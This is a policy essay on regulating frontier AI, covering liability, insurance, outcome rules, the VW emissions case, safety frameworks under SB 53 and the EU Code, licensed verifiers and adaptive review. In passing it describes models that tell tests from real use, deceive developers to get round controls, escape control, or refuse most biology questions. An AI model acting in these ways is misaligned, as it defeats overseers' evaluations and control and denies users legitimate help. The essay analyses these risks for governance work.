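One consideration is who understands the risks better. If a company understands them better than officials do, liability lets it use that knowledge. This favours liability for AI developers, but less strongly than for makers of power tools, because AI developers are often surprised by their own models too.

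Liability also tends to cost less to administer than inspection, since courts spend money only on accidents that happen, while inspectors have to visit careful firms as well.

A family that lost someone in an engineered epidemic would have difficulty suing an AI company, because they would have to trace the germ to a person and then show which of several models had helped that person. If companies expect to escape such suits, the threat of liability will hardly affect them.

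Finally, a company may be unable to pay for the harm, and then liability is a weak threat even if every victim sues.

The case of the hospital's missing allergy passes most of these tests because there is one patient, a set of records and a defendant with money, although a court may struggle to divide the blame among the software's suppliers. An engineered epidemic fails the tests of whether the injurer would be sued and could pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that regulation alone falls short because the regulator knows too little, and that liability alone falls short because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Using both is generally better than using one. That counts against both relying entirely on existing law and passing a safety statute that abolishes lawsuits.

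### Firms that can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls an injurer "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay what a court awards. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay at most 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million.

Now suppose a safeguard costing $300 million would halve the risk. It would save society an expected $500 million, so the developer ought to buy it. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for harm even if it was careful, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected payment from $200 million to $100 million. A developer that only counts money won't spend $300 million to save $100 million.

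A negligence rule works somewhat better because a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take due care. Buying the safeguard therefore removes all of its liability instead of half.

| Developer's assets | Saving from the safeguard under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Worth $300 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Under neither |
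| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Under negligence only |
| $70 billion | $350 million | $700 million | Under both |

Negligence law produces this result only if the court knows that the safeguard existed and that a careful developer would have used it. For a new kind of model, the court may know neither.

The number of AI companies that couldn't pay for a disaster they caused depends on its size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a $20 billion liability, which Trout takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Trout thought many of the start-ups would plausibly go bankrupt, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two have grown a great deal since. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to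 its securities filing, though it made an operating loss. A $20 billion judgment might no longer bankrupt it, but a $100 billion one could. Hardly any company could pay for a serious pandemic.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

Regulators have decades of experience with outcome rules outside AI, but few people have studied how well the rules worked. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, writes that the reasons for preferring such rules "remain largely theoretical and conjectural". He warns that the rules can fail when nobody can properly define, measure or monitor the performance they require.

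New Zealand's building code is the best-known failure of outcome-based rules. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed prescriptions with a code of required results, which took effect in January 1993. Builders could use any "alternative solution" that met the code, and owners could have a private certifier approve the work instead of the local council. From the mid-1990s builders put up many Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement. Many had no gap behind the skin for water to drain, and the timber was often untreated. In New Zealand's wetter climate, rain got in, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames.

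PwC estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes had failed, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the total repair cost at NZ$11.3 billion. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* treats this as the best-researched figure. The NZ Herald reports a later, much higher estimate by Peter Dyer of at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion.

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, thinks the New Zealand houses would probably have leaked under the old code too, since builders in Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with new cladding. He blames the way New Zealand checked the results. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge the unfamiliar materials, and developers could choose to be checked by whichever was easier to satisfy. Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the government didn't take up the problem until the press did in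 2002. May expects that someone would have noticed sooner under the old system. Vancouver stopped the use of its faulty cladding until Canada had updated its code.

Liability also failed because the damage appeared late. By the time owners sued, many builders had gone into liquidation or disappeared. Under New Zealand law each negligent party could be liable for the whole loss, so the councils, which could raise taxes, often paid the builders' share.

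Layton makes the best case for the reform. After converting PwC's figure to 1991 prices, discounting for time and removing failures that would have happened anyway, he estimates the cost at about NZ$1.43 billion. New Zealanders put up NZ$77 billion of buildings over the period, so productivity gains of about 1.8% would have covered it. But he discounts the repairs at 8% a year and doesn't discount the building work. Applying the same discount to both raises the required gain to roughly 3.3%. He also leaves out damage to people's health, which he couldn't quantify. The reform may have paid for itself, but that is less certain than it appears from his figure.

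The same problem would arise with AI harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of skill among hospital staff who rely on a model. An outcome rule would give the hospital no warning until the damage was widespread.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

With car exhaust, the delay is short, but the regulator can't follow every car, so it measures emissions in a laboratory. American law limited nitrogen oxides from diesel engines and left the engineering to the manufacturers. Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise the test. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the engines met the limit in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times as much on the road. Volkswagen did this for nearly seven years, which led to a $14.7 billion judgment.

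Regulators had already seen a very similar case in 1998, when the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines. The manufacturers had tuned the engines to pass at the speeds and loads the agency tested, but on long drives the engines switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. The trucks emitted over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers paid $83 million.

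*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review) compares Volkswagen's emissions cheating to schools teaching to the test. Volkswagen broke both the emissions limits and a ban on "defeat devices", but for years neither rule stopped it because officials kept measuring emissions in the laboratory. Researchers exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

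A regulator that relied on a developer's test results would be in the same position as the agency. It might be worse off, because a model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use even if nobody programmed it to cheat.

*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes a further danger, tunnel vision. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Adults couldn't open them easily either, so some left the caps off, and the risk of poisoning rose. A developer could likewise meet a rule against biological weapons by having its model refuse most questions about biology, which would hurt students and doctors.

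### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

American frontier AI laws and bills are built around an outcome that nobody has yet seen. In the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office summarises it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same figures, setting the line at more than 50 people. Under the bill, the incident must also involve one of these:

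- help, not otherwise publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that is spread across many separate incidents. If a flaw in one model led hospitals in different cities to miss allergies and 60 patients died over a year, the deaths would fall outside the definition. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost victims $2 billion and probably wouldn't count either. Other laws would have to deal with such harms.

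The bill uses its definition of catastrophe to set which risks a large developer's safety framework must address, rather than simply forbidding the catastrophe and punishing whoever causes it. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for failing in their duties. The framework therefore depends on predicting the outcome, whereas an inspector can measure the smoke from a factory chimney.

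No publicly known incident has met the definition, so developers have no failures to learn from. The lack of incidents is also weak evidence that the risk is low. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk as high as 53% a year, because a 47% chance of avoiding one each year gives about a 5% chance of avoiding one for four years. Showing from experience alone that the risk was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with models that stayed the same throughout.

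A developer's security team can still use the definition to work backwards from an escaped model to the steps that would have to come first, such as copying the weights to an outside server, and put controls on those steps. But the definition doesn't specify how much control is enough. Under the bill, licensed verifiers judge whether a very large developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, and with no catastrophes or court decisions to draw on, two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model.

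### Insurance, punitive damages and near misses

One remedy is to require developers to insure against catastrophe. In the example above, a developer with $20 billion in assets and $20 billion of cover would behave like the one with $40 billion in assets, and would buy the safeguard under a negligence rule, provided the insurer charged careless customers more. Shavell (2004) argues in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that insurance weakens the incentive to take care if insurers can't observe how careful a customer is. He also warns that the requirement may shut out firms with few assets, which in AI would include many small laboratories.

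Trout, who works for an AI insurer, wants to require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Ordinary policies almost always exclude such losses, for instance those from the failure of critical infrastructure. He expects the insurer to help more by correcting overconfidence and the race for market share than through the money it adds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a shared insurer, along with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens.

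Experience with insurance markets gives some reason for doubt. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about tort liability left vaccine makers, aircraft makers and even day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. New Zealand required its private building certifiers to carry insurance. When the leaks became public, insurers withdrew, and many certifiers, including the second-largest in Auckland, had to stop work. An insurance mandate for AI could suddenly shut down the industry after its first large claim, unless the government backed the insurer.

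The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports his argument that when a company nearly causes a catastrophe, a court should charge it for the larger risk it took. In the example, the developer's expected payment falls $800 million short of the expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. Punitive damages of $8 billion for that accident would close the gap, since 10% of $8 billion is $800 million, and a developer with $20 billion could pay them.

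The court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, probably with experts whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. American constitutional law also limits punitive awards. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be lawful, so a $50 million accident would usually support less than half a billion dollars. Larger punitive awards also make liability harder to insure, so some people who favour insurance would rather limit or bar them.

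The FRONTIER Act relies on reports of near misses. It would require every frontier developer to tell the government about critical safety incidents, which include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These events are much more common than catastrophes, and a regulator could learn from them within months.

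May describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began tracking indicators such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety equipment out of service, because serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure. Its inspectors also spent about 5,000 hours a year on baseline inspections at a typical plant with two reactors. Even so, 60% of the commission's staff who answered a government survey thought the new approach would reduce safety margins.

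AI developers would mostly report on themselves, and they would make the first judgement about whether a deception showed a materially higher risk. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless rival, so its record will look worse. Somebody in government then has to read the reports together and act on the pattern. When houses in New Zealand were leaking in the mid-1990s, feedback from the councils was weak and it was unclear who was responsible for identifying and analysing the failures, according to *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation*.

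## Rules that make companies manage their own risks

Management-based rules require each company to write and follow its own plan for controlling risks. This lets a regulator make companies look for harms that it can't foresee itself. Governments used such rules in food factories and chemical plants long before anyone proposed them for AI, so most of the evidence about them comes from those industries.

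### Meat plants and chemical works

American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding bacteria. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the system that the Department of Agriculture introduced in 1996 to deal with this, called HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points). A chicken processor, for example, charts its production and lists what could contaminate the meat at each stage. It finds the points where it can remove the danger, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each one, such as a minimum temperature. It also decides how often to check the temperature and what to do with a batch that falls short. The firm makes all these choices itself, without advance approval. Inspectors can read its records and take their own samples, and the firm breaks the law if its plan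 is deficient or it ships contaminated meat.

American regulators wrote similar rules for chemical plants after a 1984 accident at Bhopal, in India, killed more than 2,000 people. Under a 1992 regulation, a firm that handles large amounts of dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

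Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right kind of rule depends on what officials can easily find out. If officials can measure results, they should limit them directly, as they do with chimney smoke. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, officials can identify the best equipment once and require everyone to install it. Management-based rules make most sense when officials can do neither, because firms are then better placed to find the dangers and the cheapest ways to reduce them. Managers may also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. Requiring firms to look for risks sometimes also uncovers improvements that pay for themselves but that nobody had looked for.

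General-purpose AI fits this description about as well as any industry. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a guardrail works only where engineers know the course of the road. If a rule bans using race in a model, the model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may stop its developer from finding and fixing the problem. They also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't tell whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum think an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is easier to say in hindsight, but a reviewer whose job is to ask what the company hasn't tested has a fair chance of thinking of night driving.

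They accept some fixed rules. For example, a law could require chatbots to give a crisis line number to anyone who asks how to harm themselves, because people understand that danger well enough to write a rule for it.

The harder problem is getting a company to act on what it knows. Coglianese and Lazer accept that a firm has little reason to spend money protecting strangers, or to tell a regulator what it has found. A meat packer at least loses customers if it makes them ill, but if a model helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will never have been its developer's customers.

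### Fourteen states that required plans

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan to reduce the risk. In Massachusetts a factory had to trace the chemicals through its plant, write a plan for using less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The factory didn't have to carry out the plan, and the public never saw it.

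Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 factories across the United States and compared those covered by the laws with the rest. The covered factories cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. A nationwide move to cleaner production can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups. But states that pass such laws may differ in other ways that push factories to clean up, so the comparison isn't as good as an experiment. The result is still notable because the laws, at least in Massachusetts, didn't require factories to follow their own plans.

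The figures come from the factories' own reports to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report by Stavins and Miller to the US Environmental Protection Agency, points out that a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a factory cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases fall to zero, although its real releases have hardly changed. Up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts may have come from this. Some of the distortion would cancel out in a comparison between states, but a planning law gives factories an extra reason to stay just under the threshold. A law that starts at 10^26 operations gives AI developers the same kind of reason to stay just under that number.

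According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that companies report releasing, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Closer monitoring therefore doesn't necessarily improve the reported data.

Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found fewer illnesses after American regulators applied the HACCP food rules to fruit juice. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed four studies of environmental programmes and concluded that the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for governments to depend mainly on this approach. They also describe research on paper mills by Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, who sorted managers into five types, including "true believers", who went beyond what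 the law required, and "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. A compulsory plan is unlikely to change much at a laggard's mill unless somebody checks it.

Bennear could count the pounds of toxic chemicals that factories release because they release them every day, but nobody can make a similar count for engineered epidemics. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, rules meant to prevent disasters that are already rare are inherently difficult to assess. The state laws are fairly good evidence that firms find and fix ordinary problems when the law makes them look, but much weaker evidence that a plan will stop a catastrophe that has never happened.

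### What goes into a safety framework

In AI, the plan is called a safety framework. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes one for companies whose models fall in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the Act. California's SB 53 is binding and requires a framework from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

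| Step | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| List the risks | Always chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus any others the company finds | Only catastrophic risks, with nearly the same definition as in the FRONTIER Act |
| Set thresholds | Risk tiers, which the company defines by what a model can do | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
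| Test the model | During development and after release, usually with outside evaluators | Against the thresholds; the company explains how it uses outsiders |
| Add safeguards | Against misuse of the model and theft of its weights | Against misuse of the model and theft of its weights |
| Decide | Go ahead only if the company finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | Review the tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
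| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Revise | Review the framework every year | Review it every year; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |

The Code also requires companies to forecast when their models will reach the next tier. It is more specific than SB 53 about who inside the company does what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the system works. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that has to wait behind the product team for chips can't run many tests.

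The EU and California differ most in who can read the framework. The EU's AI Office receives the full text, while the public may see only a summary. In California, the company must publish its framework and may redact trade secrets and security details, but no official approves it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that identified three gaps in California's SB 53. Developers do not have to report near misses, the law does not add up related incidents that are each too small to count, and nobody can escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible.

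New York's RAISE Act will place much the same requirements on large developers as SB 53 does, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Rep. Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws, and names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act clause that would override state rules on these subjects.

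Few other governments have gone this far. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer of their own. None of those outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model.

### From a capability to a safeguard

Anthropic's handling of biological weapons risk shows how a framework is supposed to work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a biological or similar weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and couldn't rule out that it had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards the policy required above that level.

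The safeguards against misuse included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read questions and answers as they pass and block those that would help someone make such a weapon. To guard against theft, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are a very large file, so copying them out would take a long time, and the security team would have a better chance of noticing.

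It matters that Anthropic wrote down the threshold and the safeguards before it had the model, when it was under less pressure to release. It then applied the safeguards because it lacked evidence that the model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

In 2025 this was a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer has to follow its published framework. If it promised classifiers and released such a model without them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

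### A standard the company wrote

SB 53 would not help if the company had changed the threshold first. A developer could decide that helping novices no longer triggers the safeguards, and that only help useful to an expert virologist does. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but it could then release the model without classifiers and still comply with its framework.

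Companies do loosen these promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause makes sense for a single company, since holding back a model achieves little if a careless competitor has already released something similar. But if every company adopts such a clause, they could all lower their requirements to match those of the least careful one.

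A duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a specific test and pass mark can break the law by missing that mark, but it can hardly do so if it has committed only to "appropriate evaluations". Over a few years, lawyers may well replace the numbers in these documents with vague terms.

Publication limits this to some extent, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare frameworks and notice when one gets weaker. The FRONTIER Act would do more by having the Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Even so, Coglianese and Crum warn that without auditing, firms may just "go through the motions" when they write their plans. Someone outside the company therefore has to judge whether the plan is any good.

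### Licensed verifiers

Officials may not know enough to make that judgement, which is why lawmakers turned to the company's own plan. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, says its solution to this problem comes from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of meeting those goals.

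Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this approach to lawmakers, argues that Congress shouldn't write one testing method into statute, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Licensed verifiers could improve their methods every few months, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives uses two separate checks.

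| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers, in addition to the audit |
| What the outsider decides | Whether the company followed its framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence | A verifier licensed by the Under Secretary |
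| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

King compares this to grading an essay. A teacher can see in a minute whether the student answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound. In the biological weapons example, an auditor would have to pass the company that had rewritten its threshold, because the company followed its framework, while a verifier could find the new threshold inadequate.

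The verifier has access to the company's records and staff, and it sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time so the company can't withhold it. The company has 14 days to explain in writing how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report it within seven days. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

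The bill is weaker when a company gets a bad report but no catastrophe is imminent. The company must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill itself doesn't require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary could address this in the licensing regulations, which must cover when corrective action is required. Fathom wants Congress to give the government more power to make companies fix such problems early.

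### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $40 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. It would pass at any probability below 4%. If its benefits doubled, the limit would rise to 8%, so the test allows more useful models to be more dangerous.

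The benchmark also compares totals, so a company can pass while skipping a cheap safeguard. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the 1% risk, saving an expected $5 billion, fifty times its cost. The model already passes without it, so the verifier's report can leave it out, since the report has to list only the corrective actions necessary to reach the benchmark. A careful company would buy the safeguard anyway, and a court applying a negligence rule might expect it to. Congress could fix this by asking verifiers whether any further safeguard would be worth its cost.

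The bill also doesn't specify which benefits count. If customers could do most of the same work with last year's model, the new one might add perhaps $5 billion in benefits rather than $40 billion. It would fail if only those added benefits counted.

There is a case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would ban any model that nobody could prove safe. But the people who benefit are often not the people who bear the risk, and regulators in other fields commonly also limit the danger to the public.

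### Choosing your own examiner

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier. To guard against abuse, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice.

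Competition among verifiers rewards the qualities their customers, the developers, can see. King writes that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Developers can easily compare speed and price, but neither they nor the government can easily tell a rigorous verifier from a lenient one, because the catastrophes that would expose the lenient one are so rare. The builders of New Zealand's leaking homes could choose their examiners in much the same way.

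The market would also be small, since perhaps half a dozen companies meet both the revenue and the spending tests for the top tier. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the market is competitive and independent. The market may also be slow to start, because no company needs a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for clients, and the duty never begins if nobody qualifies.

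Fathom says verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill makes them accountable mainly through their licences. If a model that a verifier assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, probably nobody would take the job, because no small firm could insure itself against a pandemic. But it also means that a careless verifier risks little more than losing its business.

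These problems are the main argument for government examiners, like those who inspect banks. Their salaries don't depend on keeping the company happy. Examiners who visit every developer can compare them and notice when one has set its thresholds unusually high, and they can use secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. The main objection is that engineers who understand frontier models are scarce, and companies pay them far more than governments do. Even government examiners can also grow too close to the companies they visit.

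King proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing centre, develop shared test methods while private verifiers do the assessments. If all the verifiers ran some of the same tests, a lenient one would be easier to spot. Congress could also let the Under Secretary assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a common fund, which would remove most of a verifier's reason to please its client. But this would also remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped for, because verifiers would then be trying to impress a single official.

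## Rules built to be revised

California expects a large developer to review its safety framework every year, but legislatures seldom review their own laws that often. Planned adaptive regulation would similarly set dates in advance for gathering evidence and revising the law.

Officials will almost certainly know far more about general-purpose AI in three years than they do now, so a law written today probably contains mistakes that someone could find and correct by then. Corrections left to chance usually come only after a disaster or a scandal. Because so much of the law is guesswork, it makes sense for lawmakers to decide when they write it who will look for mistakes, on what date, and who must act on the findings.

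### Scheduling the learning

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, count a programme as planned adaptation only if the government has committed in advance to re-examine an existing rule from scratch and also makes a systematic effort to have new evidence ready by then. Many programmes meet only one of these conditions. Some agencies changed or dropped rules without finding out what the rules had achieved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a series of studies on how its past safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

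Setting a review date also helps to produce the evidence for the review. Nobody has much reason to pay for research on a rule that officials present as permanent. If a law scheduled a review of its bioweapons threshold for 2029, a laboratory could start a two-year trial with novices in 2027, knowing that officials would have to read the results.

Bennear and Wiener wrote *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. They explain that one review isn't enough because rules pile up and begin to overlap, and the world keeps changing after each review. They think reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and less frequent where each review costs the agency and society a lot.

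A toy calculation shows how these two considerations trade off. Suppose a review costs $10 million, including the disruption to companies, and the yearly harm from an ageing rule grows by $5 million for each year since the last review. With a review every *T* years, the average yearly cost in millions is 10/*T* + 5*T*/2. This is lowest at *T* = √(2 × 10 / 5) = 2 years, when the cost is $10 million a year. Reviewing every five years would cost $14.5 million a year. If the rule aged four times as fast, the best interval would only halve, to one year. In practice, nobody seems to do this calculation. In The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), Bennear and Wiener note that American statutes typically give no reason for the interval they set.

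### Devices for changing a rule

Lawmakers have several devices for building change into a law. They differ most in what happens if nobody gets round to doing anything.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An agency re-examines the rule every few years | The old rule stays |
| Automatic trigger | The law states now what duty will apply once some measured value reaches a set level | The rule changes anyway |
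| Sunset clause | The rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | The rule disappears |
| Delegated updating | The legislature lets an agency amend parts of the law | The old rule stays |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator supervises a company's trial of a new product and learns from it | The general rule stays |
| Experimental rule | An agency adopts a temporary rule in order to learn from it | The rule usually expires |

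Automatic triggers appeal to people who doubt that legislatures will ever act in time. *Adaptive AI Laws*, by the law professor Martin Skladany, proposes that politicians pass contingent laws now, with one branch that adds unemployment benefits and raises taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, and another that takes effect if AI creates them. Duties could also rise on a sliding scale as models become more capable. Automatic triggers work well for something like unemployment, which governments already measure every month, but badly for AI capability, because lawmakers have to choose the threshold years ahead. The EU's compute threshold is one such trigger, and it has aged badly.

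Experimental rules have a narrower purpose. Gubler, in another report for ACUS, defines them as rules that an agency adopts from the outset to produce information for a more permanent decision. Sandboxes serve a similar purpose in the EU, where the AI Act relies on them for regulatory learning, along with codes of practice and testing in real conditions, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026). Officials can learn a good deal about a hospital's note-summarising tool from a sandbox, but they would probably learn less about the underlying model, whose most worrying abilities have nothing to do with hospitals.

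The EU also relies heavily on delegated updating. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) scores eight EU digital laws on 14 criteria for how well they can adapt, and the AI Act does fairly well. The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and most of the rest of the Act every four years. It can amend the annexes by itself, but changing core definitions such as "AI system" requires new legislation.

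Schrepel uses the arrival of ChatGPT to show the limits of amending annexes. No amendment to an annex could have made room for a model without a set purpose, and Parliament could redesign the Act only because it hadn't yet passed. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends a modular design, which would keep liability and fundamental rights in primary law and let the Commission update thresholds and methods. That would handle expected changes, such as cheaper training. If AI changed again in a way that didn't fit the Act's basic categories, the EU would still need a new law.

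### Five programmes out of thirty-two

McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in American regulation, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They collected 32 initiatives that were supposed to revise existing rules, but only five met their definition. Those five covered air-quality standards, aircraft safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and animals. More than half of the 32 failed because the researchers couldn't confirm that the work had happened, or because it hadn't changed anything of substance. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Because the researchers had sought out promising cases, the share among all regulatory programmes must be lower.

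The Environmental Protection Agency's programme for common air pollutants is the best of the five. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit.

The reviews changed how the agency understood the problem with airborne particles. It first limited all suspended particles, mainly out of concern about visible black smoke. Studies then tied the damage to smaller particles, so the agency regulated those under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. Congress funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the Clean Air Act produces about three-quarters of the benefits of all American regulation, and that 90% of the Act's benefits come from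 controlling particles. If those estimates are right, this one adaptive rule produces about two-thirds of the total.

The agency nevertheless kept missing its deadlines. It finished reviews of the particle standard in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at intervals of ten, nine, six and eight years against a legal limit of five. It did not change its 1978 limit on lead in the air until 2008, after an environmental group had sued. McCray and colleagues report that several reviews began only after such lawsuits. They also suggest that five years may be too short for the science. That argument would be hard to make for frontier AI, where a fixed compute threshold may be out of date within two years.

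Air pollution also suits repeated review unusually well, because researchers can count the illnesses it causes, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) takes account of this difference by recommending adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies but treating extreme risks separately, with planning based on imagined scenarios.

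### Approving a medical device's next version in advance

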